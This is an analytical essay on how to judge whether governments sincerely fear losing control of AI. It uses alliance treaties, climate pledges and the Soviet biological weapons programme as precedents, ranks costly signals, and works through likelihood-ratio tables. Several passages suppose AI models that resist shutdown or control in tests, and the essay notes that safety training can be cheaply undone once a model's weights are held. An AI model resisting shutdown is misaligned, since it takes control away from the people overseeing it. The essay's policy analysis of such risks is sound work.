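Governments fail to do what they said for three main reasons. They may have lied. They may have meant it but then put another aim first, as when a minister promises to cut emissions and then approves a coal plant to prevent blackouts. Or they may have tried and failed because the legislature refused the money or officials ignored the order. Only lying shows insincerity, but outsiders can't easily tell the three apart.

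Conduct can also match words without any sincerity, if a government promises only what it was going to do anyway.

### Promises with a long record

Alliance treaties make good data because the promise is written down and war tests whether states keep it. *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) found that states fulfilled their commitments about 75% of the time. A newer count covering 200 years, *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimates that allies honoured about two-thirds of the alliances invoked by war. But FFI (2023), from Norway's defence research establishment, describes recent studies as finding a low rate of fulfilment.

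Many alliance treaties apply only to a particular enemy or region, and many don't require anyone to fight, so counting every ally that stayed out of a war as having broken its promise greatly overstates how often allies break them. Wars are also a biased sample. Aggressors prefer to attack countries whose allies look unreliable, so the alliances that were never tested may have been the more reliable ones.

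Climate pledges are a closer parallel to AI, because governments make them about a shared danger while competing with one another. NewClimate Institute's *Progress of major emitters towards climate targets 2025 update* (2025) compared the pledges of 25 large emitters with their actual policies. Of the 24 with an unconditional target for 2030, nine were clearly on track, six, including China, might be, and nine, including the United States and Britain, were off track. So between 38% and 63% were acting in line with their pledges, depending on how many of the uncertain six are counted.

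Japan Beyond Coal's *UN “Emissions Gap Report 2025”* (2025), a campaign group's summary of the UN's assessment, gives a less favorable count for the G20. Seven members were likely to meet their 2030 targets, while nine were off track or uncertain. The counts differ partly because the UN grouped uncertain cases with the failures, while NewClimate grouped them with the successes.

Russia and Iran were among the nine clearly on track. This doesn't show that Moscow worries about the climate more than London does, because Russia's target was easy. Tandon and Keating (2025), in *UNEP*, list Russia and Turkey as countries likely to cut emissions faster than they promised. They also report that the world's policies would leave emissions in 2030 about 5 billion tonnes above what governments had unconditionally pledged. That gap would shrink by around 2 billion tonnes once the United States left the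 Paris Agreement, because its pledge would no longer count, though American emissions would be the same as before. Withdrawing a pledge can therefore improve a government's record of keeping its promises.

A promise's deadline also matters, and statements that AI must always remain under human control have none. Climate Action Tracker's *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 under current policies, 2.6°C if governments also meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, and 2.1°C if they keep their binding long-term promises as well. Most of the 0.6°C difference therefore comes from promises that fall due after today's leaders have left office.

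### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In the most extreme known case of a state breaking a ban it had signed, the Soviet Union decided to cheat before it signed. Richard Nixon's government announced in November 1969 that the United States was ending its offensive biological weapons programme, and it destroyed the stockpiles over the next few years. Britain proposed a treaty. The Soviet Union opposed it at first, changed its position in 1971, and signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. But according to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, the Soviet Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet programme at the end of 1971.

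The Soviet biological weapons programme eventually had 40 to 50 facilities, many of them under Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tons of agents within a year of an order. FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated programme of its kind.

The lack of on-site inspection in the 1972 treaty gave analysts a reason for suspicion, but it did not show which superpower was cheating. Britain's draft had included inspection, and the United States and the Soviet Union left it out of the text they negotiated. The Soviet Union, which cheated, accepted the same weak terms as the United States, which really had given up its weapons.

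Vladimir Pasechnik exposed the programme when he defected to Britain in October 1989, more than 14 years after the treaty took effect. He had directed one of Biopreparat's four major research institutes, according to University of Maryland (2013). American and British leaders and officials then pressed Moscow to close the programme on as many as 15 occasions between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev repeatedly denied that it existed, although Politburo documents show that he knew about it. Reagan had rightly judged Gorbachev to be sincere about nuclear weapons, so a leader's honesty on one subject is a poor guide to his honesty on another.

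By then, Soviet military officials were also lying to Gorbachev, who was losing control of the country. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and promised to abolish it, apparently thinking that a decree would be enough. The officials who had run it kept their jobs. By Leitenberg's account, Yeltsin soon lost interest, and talks about access to the military laboratories collapsed in 1996. Yeltsin's failure looks more like neglect and weak control than the deliberate deception of Brezhnev's government, but foreigners who only counted broken promises would have missed the difference.

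The honest side also contradicted its own message. American agencies had been feeding Moscow false information about chemical and biological research since 1965, and after November 1969 they used a double agent to tell it that the United States was secretly continuing its offensive programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in 1971, and the false messages stopped by the middle of that year. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and a co-author thought the stories might have led the Soviets to expand their anthrax work. After interviewing Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the stories did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both could be right, since the stories could have increased the anthrax work without influencing that decision.

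This case shows how far a government's conduct can diverge from its words, but not how often that happens, since people study the case because it is so unusual.

### Three governments' words and conduct on AI

Nobody has a comparable rate for AI. Governments have been making promises about loss of control for only a few years, and most have no deadline or measurable target. A researcher could hardly code the New Delhi declaration as kept or broken, because it requires nothing of anyone. The 75% figure for alliances can't fill the gap, because it measures how often states keep binding treaties, not how often they believe what they say.

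Even a reliable estimate of how often governments break their promises would need careful interpretation, because a government can break a promise it meant to keep. Suppose, using invented numbers, that governments break a third of their promises on AI, and that 20% of the broken promises and 5% of the kept ones were lies. Then 10% of all the promises were lies. Seeing a government break its promise would double the chance that it had lied, to 20%, but there would still be an 80% chance that it had meant what it said.

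The table pairs what three governments have said with what they have done:

| | Stated concern | Conduct that fits it | Conduct that fits it poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Trump's "joint guardrails" | Voluntary tests of frontier models before release | About $10 million a year for the testing centre; orders to spread frontier models quickly through national security agencies |
| China | Xi's call for measures against loss of control | A state institute tests for it; the safety framework covers agents in detail | Open-weight release; a mandatory pre-release test with no item on autonomous behaviour |
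| United Kingdom | Signed the Paris Call, which names loss of control | About $80 million a year for the AI Security Institute | The institute cannot block a model |

Britain's conduct matches its words most closely, but Britain also gives up the least by acting on them, because it has no leading developer to slow down. The gap between China's words and conduct could easily come from ranking growth and independence above safety, and neither its words nor its conduct gives much reason to suspect a lie.

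In the American row, how well words match conduct depends on which of Trump's remarks one uses. American conduct closely matches his "hoax" remark of September. A Chinese analyst also hears American executives who sound far more frightened than their president. CSET notes that signals from public and private leaders can contradict one another, and that commitments on AI are more credible when both say compatible things.

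### Acts ranked by how hard they are to fake

Some conduct would be much more telling than anything in that table. The ranking below is a judgement about how rarely a government would do each thing without fearing loss of control. (Containment research means work on keeping AI systems within limits that people set, and on stopping them when they get out.)

| Act, hardest to fake first | What it costs | Other motives that could explain it | Observed? |
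|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stopping a favoured developer's training run | Time in the race | A power shortage; a feud with the company | No public case over loss of control |
| 2. Issuing secret internal orders | Officials' time; slower work | Routine caution; a document planted for spies | None public, though outsiders would rarely know |
| 3. Admitting foreign inspectors | Commercial and military secrets | Access to the rival's laboratories; looser chip controls | No public case of a government doing so; companies let Britain's institute test models |
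| 4. Forgoing a useful military system | An advantage in war | The system is unreliable or too expensive, or work continues in secret | No public case over loss of control |
| 5. Restricting open-weight release | Foreign users, influence and income | Keeping valuable models from rivals; fear of hackers | Partly: China has discussed limits, for mixed reasons |
| 6. Funding containment research | Money, so far in small amounts | Prestige; lobbying by scientists; relabelled work | Yes, on a small scale |
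| 7. Giving speeches | Almost nothing | Nearly anything | Constantly |

This ranking reflects how little reason a government would have to take each step if it didn't fear losing control of AI, not how much the step demands. A secret order to rehearse shutting down a model might take one afternoon to write, but it has no audience, so a government without that fear has little reason to write it. Giving up a weapon may be a huge sacrifice, but it ranks lower because a state can renounce a weapon in public and keep building it elsewhere, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons after signing the 1972 convention that banned them.

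The halted run comes first partly because it uses up time in the race. Patell and Guest point out that sums which look large now may seem trivial to a state that expects powerful AI to make it enormously richer. A government that hopes to win the race might regard a billion dollars of safety research as a cheap disguise, but it would be much more reluctant to give up three months of its best laboratory's time. If a second company quietly continues the same work in another province, though, the government has given up very little.

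Admitting inspectors ranks third, even though inspectors could have exposed the Soviet programme, because admitting them mainly shows that a government is willing to be checked. A government with no fear of AI might still accept them in order to get its own inspectors into the rival's laboratories.

AI is also harder to inspect than anthrax plants. According to Patell and Guest, inspectors would have to establish that the AI systems they know about are safe in the relevant way and that there are no others. Finding hidden systems might require tracking much of a country's computing power. Anyone who has a model's weights can also undo much of its safety training cheaply, so inspectors would need a way to confirm that a model they had approved had not been changed since.

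The acts ranked second to fourth could reasonably go in a different order. Restricting open weights is the hardest to rank, because it would belong near the top if the model had resisted shutdown in tests and near the bottom if the model was merely valuable.

### Adding the evidence up

An analyst can multiply the likelihood ratios of independent pieces of evidence, but most evidence about governments is not independent, and speeches are the least independent kind.

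Suppose a leader gives a speech about keeping AI under human control, and nine officials then use the same phrase in their own speeches. If each speech has a likelihood ratio of 1.3, an analyst who treats all ten as independent would get a combined ratio of 1.3¹⁰, or about 13.8. The analyst would then raise their estimate that the leadership fears loss of control from 50% to 93%, and would be counting ten conference speeches as stronger evidence than a halted training run.

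That is absurd, because officials repeat a leader's phrase whatever the leadership fears. Say that each of the nine would do so with probability 0.95 if the leadership is afraid and 0.94 if it isn't. Each repetition then has a ratio of about 1.01, and all nine together have a ratio of 1.1. The ten speeches come to 1.3 × 1.1 = 1.43, for an estimate of 59%. The leader's speech alone would have given 57%. So the ten count as roughly one piece of evidence. (Alliance data have the same problem. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* attributes the low reliability of multilateral alliances since 1945 to a few closely related cases.)

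Overlap is less obvious when the texts look different. The next table uses invented ratios to combine some of the main evidence on whether China's leaders fear losing control of AI. The middle column shows the weight of each item on its own, and the last column shows how much it adds to the rows above it.

| Evidence | Ratio alone | Ratio given the rows above |
|---|---|---|
| Xi's speech in Shanghai | 1.3 | 1.3 |
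| The 2026 safety framework on models that resist shutdown | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| The *Qiushi* essay, including its mild remedies | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Chen Yixin's omission of loss of control | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Beijing's rejection of Amodei's plan | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Permission to publish open weights | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| No public halt of a favoured company | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| **All together** | **1.75** | **1.16** |

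The framework and the *Qiushi* essay count for less as evidence because they were written by people who had heard Xi's speech and read the same news about OpenAI's models. The government's failure to halt any company counts for slightly less because a government that allows open release to help its companies compete would seldom stop one of them, even if it feared losing control of AI.

Starting from even odds that the fear is sincere, the middle column gives a probability of 64% and the last column gives 54%. Most of the apparent evidence for sincerity came from counting one summer's news and one leader's line several times.

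The result also depends heavily on the ratio for open weights. An analyst who doubts that a frightened government would have strong competing reasons to allow publication might use 0.21 instead of 0.63. That change alone would lower the result from above 50% to 28%.

Starting odds matter even more. The next table shows the final odds for three analysts with different starting odds, and how those would change if Beijing then halted a favoured company's training run because the model had resisted control. That halt gets a ratio of 10 and replaces the last piece of evidence in the table above.

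| Starting estimate | Evidence treated as independent | Allowing for overlap | Allowing for overlap, after a halted run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 16% | 11% | 59% |
| 50% | 64% | 54% | 93% |
| 80% | 88% | 82% | 98% |

The sceptic starts at 10% and the believer at 80%, a gap of 70 points. After all the existing evidence the gap is 71 points, so each can read the whole record and feel confirmed. The halted run would narrow the gap to 39 points and move the sceptic above 50%.

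Analysts have no base rate to start from, because nobody knows how often leaders come to fear a technology that their own scientists warn about. An agency would do better to give its minister all three rows than to pick one.
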